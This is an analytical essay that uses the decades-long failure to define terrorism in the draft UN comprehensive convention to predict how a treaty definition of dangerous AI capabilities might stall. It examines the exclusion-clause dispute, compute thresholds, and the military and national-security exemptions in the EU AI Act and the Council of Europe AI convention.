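# Why international agreement on defining dangerous AI capabilities may stall: what the failure to define terrorism predicts

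## What a treaty definition does

A treaty definition is the clause in which states agree what a word covers in that treaty. It can be wider or narrower than the everyday meaning, and the parties' duties depend on it. States have tried since the 1930s to define terrorism in a general treaty, and the latest attempt, the UN draft comprehensive convention on international terrorism (the draft convention), which India proposed in 1996, is still unfinished. Some governments and researchers now want an international agreement on the most dangerous AI systems. Its drafters would also need a definition, whether of the systems, what people do with them, or the harm that might follow.

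The main obstacle to defining terrorism has been political disagreement over whose violence the word should cover, rather than drafting. Saul (2021), in *Defining Terrorism in International Law*, points out that a treaty can define anything its parties want it to define, and that lawyers now broadly agree that terrorism's core meaning is criminal violence intended to intimidate a population or to coerce a government or international organisation. The political disagreement has lasted for decades because a great deal depends on the definition once a treaty is in force.

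A treaty's definitions determine which AI models it covers. Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model that can help users design a disease-causing virus or bacterium, and states have a treaty on "catastrophic AI". If the treaty covers only "AI systems built for weapons development", it doesn't apply to this model. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of terms for advanced AI, makes the same point about legislation, where definitions set the limits of a law and of an agency's power to enforce it. The review also describes "governance misspecification", in which drafters pick a term as a proxy for what they care about, and the proxy later stops matching it. In the 1990s, for example, US export controls applied to "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and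 officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade.

Within the treaty's scope, the definition triggers obligations. Once the pathogen model meets it, the company might have to report the model, submit it for testing or stop offering it, and its home state might have to pass a criminal law. Inspectors also need the definition to know what to look for. They can't measure whether a model is "AI that threatens humanity". They can at least compare a limit on the number of calculations used in training with a data centre's chips and records, though such a limit may miss the danger that the drafters had in mind.

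A treaty definition can also assign blame. Saul recounts how the word "terrorism" first described the French revolutionary state's own reign of terror, and has since been applied to state or non-state violence depending on who was condemning it. A legal definition gives such a label official weight. A government might likewise feel accused if its leading company's model were labelled "catastrophic", although this extrapolates from Saul, who writes only about terrorism. That would explain why a state could accept a definition as guidance for inspectors but reject the same wording as an accusation.

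### Extradition and the Marseille fugitives

A failed extradition led to the first serious attempt to define terrorism in a treaty. On 9 October 1934, a Macedonian separatist assassinated King Alexander of Yugoslavia in Marseille. The French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, died in the same attack, which Croatian nationalists had organised. France asked Italy to hand over two of the Croatian suspects, Ante Pavelić and Eugen Kvaternik, for trial.

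Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both states. The two laws need not use the same name for it. Under the UN General Assembly's *Model Treaty on Extradition* (1990), a template for agreements between pairs of states, states consider the conduct as a whole, regardless of how each country categorizes it. The Marseille case met the dual criminality requirement because murder was a crime in both France and Italy, so neither country needed an offence called terrorism.

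The obstacle was the political offence exception, which lets a state refuse extradition for crimes it regards as political. On 23 November 1934 the appeal court in Turin refused the French request under the Franco-Italian extradition treaty of 1870, which excluded political crimes in Article 3. The published case report, *In re Pavelic and Kwaternik* (1940), lists the decision under "Ordinary Crimes Committed for Political Motives". A trial in Italy also looked unlikely, according to *Request Refused* (1934), a wire report from Rome in the Taranaki Daily News.

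Lawyers immediately argued about the ruling. Critics said that the exception exists because a state may not give its own political enemies a fair trial, and that this worry did not arise because France, not Yugoslavia, had made the request. Lubenoff (1935), in *Die völkerrechtliche Lage auf dem Balkan*, a German law-journal report, replied that the 1870 treaty did not support that reading. Lubenoff argued that a political offence is criminal only from the standpoint of one state's political order, and that the exception follows from that. Jansson (2020), in *Terrorism, Criminal Law and Politics*, offers a political explanation, which is that Italy hoped to weaken Yugoslavia and that a broad idea of political crime suited its interests in the Balkans. The two accounts are compatible, because the undefined term left room for both the legal argument and the political interest behind it. *Extradition*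 (2018), a teaching module from UNODC, the UN's crime office, notes that "political crime" has no universally accepted definition, so that room remains.

Lubenoff also describes a case in which one sentence in a treaty could have led to the opposite outcome for a suspect in the same assassination. Bulgaria had asked Turkey to hand over Ivan Mihailov, the leader of a Macedonian revolutionary organisation, and press reports said that Turkey had refused. But a 1929 convention between the two countries stated that an attack on a head of state did not count as a political offence. If Bulgaria had been able to tie Mihailov to the Marseille killing, Turkey would have been obliged to extradite him.

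The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, tried to write such a definition for all states. Its 1937 terrorism convention defined acts of terrorism as "criminal acts directed against a State" that were meant to create "a state of terror" in particular persons, a group or the general public. States had to criminalize a list of such acts. But the duty to extradite remained subject to the law and practice of the country receiving the request, so, as Jansson explains, states could still use the political offence exception. The convention therefore did not secure the extradition that had prompted the effort. Twenty-four states signed it, but only India ratified it, and it never entered into force.

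Later treaty-makers connected the two. The UN model treaty, as amended in 1997, keeps the political offence exception but bars a state from using it for any offence that the state has promised, in a multilateral treaty, to prosecute if it does not extradite. Under that rule, once states have agreed on a definition of an offence and made that promise, a court in Turin's position could no longer call the offence political. An agreed definition therefore helps states that want suspects handed over, but limits the discretion that other states want to keep.

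The Marseille killing happened in peacetime. In a war, humanitarian law, the international law that governs conduct in armed conflict, would have applied instead. Its purpose, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions*, is to limit the effects of armed conflict by protecting people who take no part in the fighting and by restricting weapons and methods. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy soldier in battle, but a deliberate attack on civilians is a war crime. Anyone who defines terrorism therefore has to decide whether the definition should cover violence in armed conflict, which already has its own law. The draft convention has been stuck for more than twenty years on an exclusion clause, a provision that places certain actors or activities outside a treaty.

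### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, writing software and answering questions about viruses. A developer can therefore build a model that can help design a pathogen without intending to. Because the most capable models keep improving, the term refers to a model's capability relative to others of its time, not to a fixed level.

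Developers train such a model by having computers work through a huge quantity of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models of the usual design, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

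That is a little under the best-known legal threshold, set by the European Union's AI Act, which treats general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most of them also use a compute threshold, at levels between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Compute is attractive partly because training at this scale needs chips from a concentrated supply chain, which outsiders can detect and count. It is also attractive because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. That pattern is not guaranteed to hold, so the review treats compute as an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look. The size of a training run does not show, for example, whether the model learned any virology.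 Researchers also disagree on what to count. Some would include only the main training run, while others would add the compute used to improve the model later or to run it once finished.

### Capability, misuse and outcome

Discussions of "dangerous AI" tend to run together three different things that a treaty could define.

One is a capability, meaning what a system can do. Under a capability definition, the treaty covers the pathogen model as soon as it can give a user material help, even if it has never left the company's servers and nobody has asked it about a virus. The duties fall on the developer and on the state where the developer works, and the evidence has to come from testing. Test results are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that can answer biology questions cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a biological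 weapon.

Misuse is what a person does with the system. The model itself may be lawful, and the offence lies in the person's conduct and usually also in their intention. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could ask the model nearly identical questions. Definitions of terrorism mostly work this way too, and the core meaning Saul describes combines an act with a purpose. Dual criminality and the political offence exception also apply to misuse, since states extradite people, not software. They might cause more trouble than they did in 1934. Someone who used the model to design a pathogen but never made it may have committed a crime in one country but not in another, so the second country could refuse to extradite them. The Turin court did not face this problem because murder was a crime in both countries.

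An outcome is the harm itself, such as an outbreak that kills more than a stated number of people. Governments could probably agree fairly easily that such an event was a catastrophe. But the definition is met only when it is too late to prevent the harm, and investigators would then have to establish that the model made a difference, which could be very hard if the attacker was a trained biologist. Drafters could instead write "a system that could cause" that many deaths, but they would then be defining a capability again and would need the tests.

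The choice of definition also determines which dangers a treaty leaves out. Scholefield and colleagues include loss of human control over an AI system among the risks they discuss. If a system released a pathogen without any person intending it, there might be no offender under a treaty that covers only misuse. A definition based on outcomes would cover the release, and one based on capabilities might have covered the system beforehand.

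### The position in December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no treaty in force defines a catastrophic AI capability. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU's compute threshold is binding law within the Union, but other states have not accepted it as a common definition.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in late September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington on 25 September then ended without a binding agreement on AI, as *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) recounts. The two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to discuss a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. Even a notification mechanism would require them to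 decide what counts as an incident.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In 2025 the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on prohibitions. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, in an announcement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain hopes to turn the idea into a G20 accord in 2027, the proposed Manchester Compact. Talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, have gone on longer. In the latest UN round, which ended in November, countries agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

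There is no AI treaty text to examine, but the terrorism negotiations can serve as a source of predictions if each supposed cause of their failure could also be observed in talks about AI. Observers can check whether governments want their own armed forces and agencies left out, whether some governments regard as legitimate the conduct that others want to ban, whether the label would fall mainly on a few identifiable states, and whether one objector could hold up the text. Any cause found in the AI talks should produce a similar deadlock, while any that is missing should leave room for agreement that the terrorism negotiators never had.

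## How the terrorism convention stalled over exemptions

By 2002 the diplomats negotiating the draft convention had agreed on most of its 27 articles, including, according to Saul, the definition of the offence. They still haven't agreed on the exclusion clause. The dispute is mainly about people who take up arms against a foreign occupation and soldiers who kill unlawfully when there is no war. Earlier attempts to define terrorism had run into the same argument.

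### From the League to the Rome Statute

The League of Nations' 1937 definition is circular because it relied on the phrase "a state of terror" to define terrorism. Critics objected at the time that the phrase was ambiguous and open to abuse, Saul writes, and the drafters rejected proposals to define terrorism as a means to a political end. The convention's list of punishable acts would at least have given courts a starting point. But the convention covered only crimes against a state, so it would have excluded a government's terrorising of its own people. By the 1970s, many states wanted a definition that included state violence.

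The UN took up the question in 1972, after Palestinian militants attacked Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics. The United States proposed a treaty against killing, seriously injuring or kidnapping people across borders in order to damage a state's interests or win concessions from it. The draft exempted acts by or against a state's soldiers during hostilities, so it would not have covered guerrillas who attacked soldiers in a war (Casey-Maslen, 2024). Arab and African states and China still opposed the draft, which they saw as an attempt to criminalise national liberation movements. Some of those movements could not have used the exemption, because they were too loosely organised, or fought at too low an intensity, to be parties to an armed conflict under humanitarian law.

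As a compromise, the UN Secretary-General, Kurt Waldheim, asked the General Assembly to put terrorism on its agenda. The Assembly agreed, but added to the item's title a study of underlying causes that "lie in misery, frustration, grievance and despair". *The United Nations' Efforts at Combatting International Terrorism* (Singh, 2017) recounts that the chairman of the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, reported that definition was the hardest question. Every member was prepared in principle to condemn international terrorism, but it seemed impossible to do so without first identifying it more precisely. A special committee of 35 states debated the subject between 1973 and 1979 without agreeing on a definition, the causes or countermeasures. Many newly independent states instead wanted international law to condemn Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory and apartheid in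 South Africa. In the meantime, governments turned to sectoral treaties.

More agreement became possible after the Cold War. In 1994 the General Assembly adopted a declaration condemning "criminal acts intended or calculated to provoke a state of terror" for political purposes, and called such acts unjustifiable whatever their cause. The declaration brought back the League's circular phrase and added the political purpose that the League's drafters had rejected. It created no crime and nobody could be extradited under it, which probably made it easier to accept for states that had spent the 1970s arguing. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 118 mostly developing states, still distinguished terrorism from struggles for self-determination, meaning a people's right to decide its own political status, and still asked for a legal definition.

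Four years later, states had to decide whether the new International Criminal Court could prosecute terrorism, so a definition would have had legal consequences. The draft of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, contained three terrorism offences: organising or supporting violence against another state to create terror, the crimes in six sectoral treaties, and indiscriminate violence with firearms, explosives or dangerous substances. At the 1998 conference, 34 states spoke in favour of including terrorism and 23 spoke against. The delegates left it out and adopted a resolution regretting that they could not agree on a "generally acceptable definition".

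The resolution simplifies what happened. Violence in national liberation struggles was contentious, but Saul also lists other objections. Some governments feared that terrorism cases would politicise the new court, and others thought national courts were better suited to try them. Many of the 23 accepted that terrorism was a serious crime but wanted a clearer definition before including it. The Rome conference, which had an entire court to set up, is therefore evidence that the definition was one obstacle among several.

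### The offence in Article 2(1)

India wanted a treaty that would cover terrorism in general. Singh, a former legal adviser to India's foreign ministry, quotes a 1994 letter to the UN Secretary-General in which India argued that existing treaties dealt with the problem piecemeal. Terrorists often planned an attack in one country, carried it out in another and sought refuge elsewhere, sometimes with a state's backing. India asked for an "umbrella convention" that would require every party to prosecute suspects or extradite them. In December 2000, the General Assembly assigned a committee to draft one. The attacks of 11 September 2001 spurred the negotiators on, and they reached their partial agreement the following year.

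Draft Article 2(1) defines the offence, and a prosecutor would have to prove an act, a harm and a purpose. The full text is in the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2010), a report by the working group in which states negotiate the convention.

A person can commit the offence "by any means", as long as they act "unlawfully and intentionally". The article lists no methods, so it would cover someone who drives a truck into a crowd, as an attacker did in Nice in 2016. Singh notes that no existing treaty directly covers that method. The word "unlawfully" means some rule of law must already forbid the conduct, so a police officer who lawfully shoots a hostage-taker commits no offence.

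The harm can be death or serious injury to any person, or serious damage to public or private property, including infrastructure and the environment. Lesser property damage also counts if it causes, or is likely to cause, major economic loss. Attempts and credible, serious threats are also offences.

The purpose must be to intimidate a population, or to compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting. A court may infer this purpose from the nature or context of the act. Someone who blows up a power station to force the release of prisoners meets all three elements, but an owner who blows it up for the insurance money does not, because the purpose is missing. This test avoids the circularity of the League's definition, since a judge can decide whether an attacker was trying to compel a government without deciding what terror is.

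Under some national laws, prosecutors must also prove a political, religious or ideological motive. The draft convention has no such requirement and no exemption for good causes. Saul notes that assassinating Hitler would therefore be terrorism just as much as assassinating the head of a democracy that respects rights. The draft also has no exception for protest, and Casey-Maslen thinks the article could cover violent demonstrations against a government if foreigners took part or were among the victims. Their involvement matters because the draft generally excludes cases in which the crime, the suspect and the victims all belong to one country and no other state has grounds for jurisdiction.

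### Two versions of the exclusion clause

Saul sees the dispute over exceptions as really a debate about what terrorism is. The two main rival texts of the exclusion clause date from 2002. The Coordinator, the diplomat responsible for finding a compromise, circulated one. The other came from the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a bloc now with 57 member states, then called the Organisation of the Islamic Conference. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2005), an earlier working group report, prints both.

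The two versions have the same opening and closing paragraphs. The opening one preserves everyone's other rights and duties under international law. The closing one makes clear that an exclusion does not make an unlawful act lawful or prevent prosecution under other laws. The versions differ by about a dozen words, all in the two middle paragraphs.

| What the wording settles | Coordinator's text | OIC text |
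|---|---|---|
| Whose activities in an armed conflict fall outside the convention | "armed forces" | "the parties" |
| Whether the clause mentions occupation | No | Yes: "including in situations of foreign occupation" |
| When the official activities of a state's military fall outside it in peacetime | When they are "governed by other rules of international law" | When they are "in conformity with international law" |

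In 2005 supporters of the Coordinator's text argued that "armed forces" had a clear meaning in humanitarian law, and that a criminal treaty needed such precision. They worried that "parties" would exempt a broad range of non-state groups and could give a legal basis for suicide bombings. The OIC's supporters replied that the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties of humanitarian law, already use "parties", and that the draft convention could define the word if necessary. They also thought it unfair to favor armed forces over others whose wartime conduct humanitarian law also covers.

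Much of this argument depends on whether rebels can be "armed forces". Some states have suggested that only national militaries qualify. Saul considers that wrong, because the article of the Geneva Conventions on conflicts between states and armed groups uses "armed forces" for both sides. Casey-Maslen agrees and notes that the clause itself uses "armed forces" in one place and "military forces of a State" in another, which would be unnecessary if the two meant the same thing. Singh also understands the Coordinator's text to cover state and non-state forces. If they are right, an organised rebel group gains nothing from the OIC's wording.

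The OIC's proposal might benefit civilians who join the fighting without belonging to any organised force. Saul suspects that the OIC may be trying to exempt them, and objects that people outside a disciplined force may be more likely to attack civilians. An example from Casey-Maslen makes the OIC's position easier to understand. A 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings contains the same "armed forces" wording, and Casey-Maslen reads it as classifying the Ukrainian civilians who threw Molotov cocktails at Russian troops in 2022 as international terrorists.

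The words on foreign occupation should, in principle, change very little, because humanitarian law already treats occupation as a form of international armed conflict, as Saul and Casey-Maslen both explain. Some delegations in 2005 called the phrase superfluous, while others feared it would suggest that the convention did not apply in occupied territory at all. The OIC's supporters answered that the phrase stated the law correctly. The two texts may still differ in effect. Casey-Maslen accepts another scholar's point that the exclusion in the bombings treaty would not cover armed resistance to an occupier if the resistance itself was too limited to amount to an armed conflict. A state that wanted to protect such resistance would have a reason to mention occupation.

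The clearest legal difference is in the wording on peacetime. Maria Telalian of Greece, a later Coordinator, confirmed in 2010 that the phrase "governed by other rules of international law" in the Coordinator's text covers both lawful and unlawful conduct. A soldier who kills unlawfully while on duty therefore still falls outside the convention under that text, although other laws may apply. Under the OIC's text, the soldier loses the exclusion by breaking international law. The OIC's text also uses "governed by" for wartime, so it would have held state militaries in peacetime to a stricter standard than armed groups in a conflict.

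The governments that favour a broad military exclusion, most notably the United States and the United Kingdom according to Singh, want national military law to deal with their soldiers. Telalian explained that almost every country has separate rules and often separate courts for its military, and that peacekeepers have their own rules. Supporters of the exclusion add that the UN Charter and the law on state responsibility already cover violence by states. The OIC replies, as Saul describes it, that the convention should treat excessive state violence as terrorism even where other international law applies. The convention would make individuals criminally liable in cases where a state's violation of human rights otherwise might not.

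### Three incidents under the two texts

The table shows how each text would apply to three invented incidents. All three meet the definition in Article 2(1) and involve more than one country. The armed group in the first two is organised and is fighting the occupier in an armed conflict.

| Incident | Coordinator's text | OIC text |
|---|---|---|
| An armed group under occupation attacks a military post | Outside the convention if the group counts as "armed forces"; terrorism if only state militaries do | Outside the convention |
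| The same group bombs a market | Outside the convention, but a war crime, if the group counts as "armed forces"; otherwise terrorism | Outside the convention on a literal reading, but a war crime; OIC supporters deny that their text exempts it |
| A state's soldiers kill protesters in peacetime | Outside the convention, even if the killings were unlawful | Terrorism if the killings broke international law |

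The two texts lead to the same result for the attack on the military post if Saul, Casey-Maslen and Singh are right about "armed forces". Even if their reading is wrong, the attackers might escape a terrorism charge. Saul has proposed that courts use humanitarian law to decide whether an act is "unlawful" under a terrorism treaty, and humanitarian law does not prohibit attacks on military targets as such. The occupying power could still prosecute the attackers under other laws.

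The market bombing is a harder case. Supporters of the OIC's text insisted in 2005 that it did not exempt attacks on civilians, and that any such attack would be prosecuted under either the convention or humanitarian law. Opponents saw a loophole. But the Coordinator's text also exempts the bombing if organised armed groups count as "armed forces", because it leaves out acts governed by humanitarian law, and that law governs attacks on civilians by forbidding them. Saul criticises the text for this. The bombers could still face war crimes charges, but terrorism laws often give investigators stronger powers and reach more of the people who helped, so he sees some benefit in making the attack a crime under both. If the states concerned had also joined the 1997 bombings treaty, that treaty would take precedence for a bombing, and it has the same wording as the Coordinator's text. The choice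 between the two texts might therefore matter more if the group used guns.

The texts plainly lead to opposite results in the case of the protesters, which leaves little room for a dispute about interpretation. The result could also depend on who fired. The draft convention defines a state's military forces as those organised, trained and equipped primarily for national defence or security, together with people under their formal command. An ordinary police force may not fit that definition, in which case a police officer could face a terrorism charge under the Coordinator's text when a soldier who obeyed the same order could not. Casey-Maslen makes a similar point about the French secret agents who blew up the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985. They do not appear to have been members of the armed forces, so the exclusion would not have protected them.

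Cuba proposed to deal with such cases by making it an offence for someone in control of a state's troops to order or permit terrorist acts. It argued in 2005 that commanders should not have a "blank cheque". Opponents replied that the draft convention already covered this, and that the proposal came close to treating states as criminals. They also didn't want to reopen the definition in Article 2.

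### Is the obstacle political or technical?

Saul claims that the problem is political. If it were purely technical, clearer wording should have resolved it, but Casey-Maslen reports that a clearer text suggested by Jordan in July 2005 did not break the deadlock. Jordan's text would have excluded everything that humanitarian law governs in an armed conflict except the killing or serious injury of protected civilians. The convention would then have covered the market bombing but not the attack on the military post, and nobody would have had to decide whether rebels were "armed forces". One likely difficulty is that the text would also have exposed a state's soldiers to terrorism charges if they deliberately killed civilians in a war.

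Other compromises failed as well. In 2005 the working group discussed a preamble affirming the right of peoples to self-determination and the right of those forcibly deprived of it "to struggle to that end". Some delegations feared that this would condone terrorism. Others welcomed the reference to self-determination but thought it did not address their objections to the exclusion clause.

Telalian presented a fuller package in 2007. It kept the Coordinator's wording on armed forces and the military, but added that acts amounting to terrorism would remain punishable under other laws, and that the convention would not affect the rules on acts that are lawful in war. By 2010 Telalian believed a substantial group of states would accept it. Others still preferred the 2002 proposals, and some of them wanted to know, before committing, whether the states that had rejected the Coordinator's 2002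 text would accept the new one. Telalian also raised the possibility of removing "comprehensive" from the convention's title, which might have made it easier to leave state violence to other treaties.

Five years later, the working group's chairman, Rohan Perera of Sri Lanka, prepared a table comparing the texts. Some delegations complained that it gave a skewed impression of the negotiations. Others stressed that small differences in wording could reflect serious differences of view. According to Perera's report to the Sixth Committee, *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (United Nations, 2015), several delegations described the remaining issues as political rather than legal, and Perera agreed. The group could not agree on a recommendation about how to proceed.

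Diplomats' descriptions of the problem deserve some caution. A government that is happy with the proposed text has an interest in saying that only political will is missing, since this implies that the other side should give way. There are also real legal uncertainties, such as the position of civilians who fight. In 2015 some delegations wanted states to settle what the terms in the clause meant before going further, while others thought this unrealistic and would have left it to the courts. Saul, too, accepts that technical questions have been difficult, including how to avoid a definition that covers too much or too little.

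Even so, the record mostly supports Saul. As Saul suggests, defining "armed forces" to include non-state groups would remove much of the uncertainty about rebels. This would take only one sentence, but some governments would then have to acknowledge in a treaty that certain attacks on their soldiers were not terrorism. In the dispute over peacetime, states understand both phrases well enough but want different results. If AI negotiations went the same way, governments could largely settle a definition of dangerous capability, and the treaty could still stall over whose systems it exempted. This inference from the terrorism talks does not appear in the sources on them.

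The dispute is political, but neither side's case is merely a pretext. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement and the OIC invoke self-determination, a peremptory norm of international law, meaning one from which states may not depart. Under the Coordinator's text, people who take up arms for self-determination in violence that falls short of an armed conflict would be terrorists, while the soldiers opposing them would be exempt. Casey-Maslen finds this clearly problematic, although customary law recognises no right to use force to achieve self-determination. Arab, African and OIC states had already exempted liberation struggles in their regional conventions of 1998 and 1999, and Singh notes that governments cite regional definitions like these in the UN talks. Saul criticises those exemptions for implying that a just cause can justify any means.

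Western states see the draft convention as a tool for catching and trying individuals, and argue that it is the wrong place to settle questions such as self-determination. India objects that an exemption based on the cause would let governments shelter terrorists they sympathise with. Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India* reported that in July 2026 India's UN ambassador, P. Harish, called for an end to any distinction "between good or bad terrorists". The article, from the Indian news agency IANS, names Pakistan as an opponent of the convention and accuses it and some other countries of presenting terrorists as "freedom fighters". When Pakistan joined the bombings treaty, it declared that nothing in the treaty applied to armed struggles for self-determination against foreign occupation, and many states objected.

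### The negotiations in 2025 and 2026

The working group met on 17 October and 6 November 2025. According to the UN Sixth Committee's page *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* for that session, delegations again called for distinguishing terrorism from struggles against colonial rule and foreign occupation. Some wanted a high-level conference to resolve the outstanding issues. Others thought it might be premature to convene a treaty conference while states still disagreed on key concepts. On 21 November the committee adopted, without a vote, a resolution recommending another working group for 2026.

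A separate UN text on terrorism did go to a vote the following summer. It was a review of the Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, a plan of action that the General Assembly adopted in 2006 and usually reviews about every two years. States had approved every earlier review by consensus, but on 1 July 2026 the United States called for a vote. The UN's record, *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, gives the result as 140 in favour, 3 against and 1 abstention. Argentina and Israel joined the United States in voting no. Japan abstained, but later said this was a technical error and it had meant to vote yes. Another 49 countries were absent.

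The resolution urged states to make every effort to conclude a comprehensive convention, but the three states that voted against it gave other reasons for doing so. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, the American delegate called the text "bloated" and objected to its references to gender and diversity programmes. The United States had offered a 14-paragraph alternative and later one of 55 paragraphs. Israel's delegate complained that the text was almost identical to the one from June 2023 and took no account of the attack on Israel that October. Argentina said a more thorough review was needed. Saul's *A House Divided*, published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, also describes the outcome as a "technical rollover" of the 2023 text. The vote is evidence of worsening relations at the UN, but it offers little evidence about the exclusion clause.

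The dispute over occupation had also come up in earlier reviews. In 2018 the General Assembly adopted the review by consensus, but the United States and Israel dissociated themselves from a passage on ending foreign occupation, according to *The United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy Review* (2018) by the advocacy group Human Rights Voices. Because the resolution was not a criminal treaty, they could reject that passage and let the rest pass.

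When the Sixth Committee returned to the draft convention in October 2026, India again called for its early adoption and for legal action against everyone behind the Pahalgam massacre, a 2025 attack on tourists in Kashmir, according to IANS's *India calls for early adoption of international pact against terrorism* (2026). A few days later, India also proposed that a planned treaty on crimes against humanity should cover terrorism, according to IANS's *Terrorism should be considered crimes against humanity* (2026). The proposal was limited to terrorist acts "meeting the requisite threshold", in the words of webindia123's *India calls for terrorist acts meeting threshold to be recognised as crimes* (2026). It resembles the attempt to include terrorism in the Rome Statute, and negotiators would again have to decide which acts qualify and whether liberation movements or state forces can commit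 them. As far as public reporting shows, the committee reached no agreement on the exclusion clause in its autumn session.

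## Who would be exempt from an AI agreement

Negotiations over the exclusion clause in the draft convention on terrorism have been deadlocked since 2002, but governments have already agreed on several exclusions in AI law. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both exclude military systems, and China has proposed export controls that would exempt most of the ways people abroad use Chinese models. None of these texts is a treaty on dangerous capability, but governments would probably ask for similar exemptions if they negotiated one.

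### The defence exclusion in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves member states their powers over national security and exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of who does this, so it covers a private company that builds targeting software for an army as well as the army itself. It also applies if an American firm analyses satellite images on its own servers in Virginia and sends the results to a European defence ministry, as long as nobody in the Union uses the results for anything else.

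The EU gives its reasons in *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble. Its founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law applies to defence policy. ECNL (2022), a European non-profit law centre, found that an earlier compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the EU Council gave a rationale for excluding military purposes. Supporters of a broad military exclusion in the terrorism talks similarly argued that other law already covers soldiers. The argument seems weaker for AI, because humanitarian law restricts how an army may attack but gives little guidance on testing a general-purpose model or protecting it from theft.

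The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if the police start using the army's system, the Act applies to that use. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, explains that a company selling to both security agencies and other customers would in effect have to develop two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build their own systems, so they depend on such companies. Vogiatzoglou therefore suspects that the exclusion may be more of a power play than a rule governments will use much.

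It also covers only "AI systems". The Act distinguishes a system from the general-purpose model inside it, and the exclusion for scientific research mentions both. On a literal reading, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU keeps its duties for that model even if an army is one of its customers. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model built solely for an army.

The exclusion favours member states' armed forces and intelligence agencies, along with their suppliers, and critics think it goes too far. In 2020 the EU's top court held that the national security exception to EU law covers only what governments do without involving private companies. The AI Act's wording does not make that distinction, so it arguably conflicts with the court's case law, according to Vogiatzoglou. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to areas such as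 border management, and EU countries have no common definition of national security to prevent this. The court has tried to separate national security from ordinary public security by asking whether a threat is serious and present or foreseeable, but a developer can hardly answer that question years before anyone uses the system. The dispute over "armed forces" in the terrorism talks raised the same difficulty, because the terms of an exclusion clause also need to be defined.

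### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Article 3 of its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) excludes national defence altogether. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to its national security activities, but may choose to. The exemption comes with the understanding that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

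An intelligence agency that uses AI to sort intercepted messages could therefore avoid the convention's rules on transparency and oversight, but the human rights treaties its state has joined would still bind it. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong given the added understanding, though it mostly restates duties the state already had.

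Article 3 also leaves out research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act has a similar research exclusion, and neither text was designed mainly to address catastrophic risk. The convention's exclusion is still the provision that matters most for the pathogen model described earlier, because the developer could keep the model in-house for months, during which the convention might not apply.

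The convention's rules for private companies reflect a dispute over whom the treaty should bind. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had called for an instrument "addressed to all stakeholders". Eleven non-member states also took part in the negotiations, and one of them, the United States, wanted the treaty to cover companies only where a state opted in, according to press reports at the time. The European Commission, which represented the EU in the talks (Council of Europe, *Explanatory Report*, 2024), reportedly wanted companies covered. The final text accommodates both positions. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also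 traces the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

Objections to the national security exclusion came largely from civil society. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from CINGO, the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs, starts from the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state must ratify. That convention does not exclude national security from its scope, so Vogiatzoglou finds the exclusion in the AI convention particularly hard to justify. The defence exclusion was less open to dispute because, as the European Commission (2025) notes, it follows the Council of Europe's statute.

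SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exemptions as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". If that is right, the exemptions were needed to get countries to agree to the treaty, and the people who objected most to them had no vote.

### Exemptions by user and type of access

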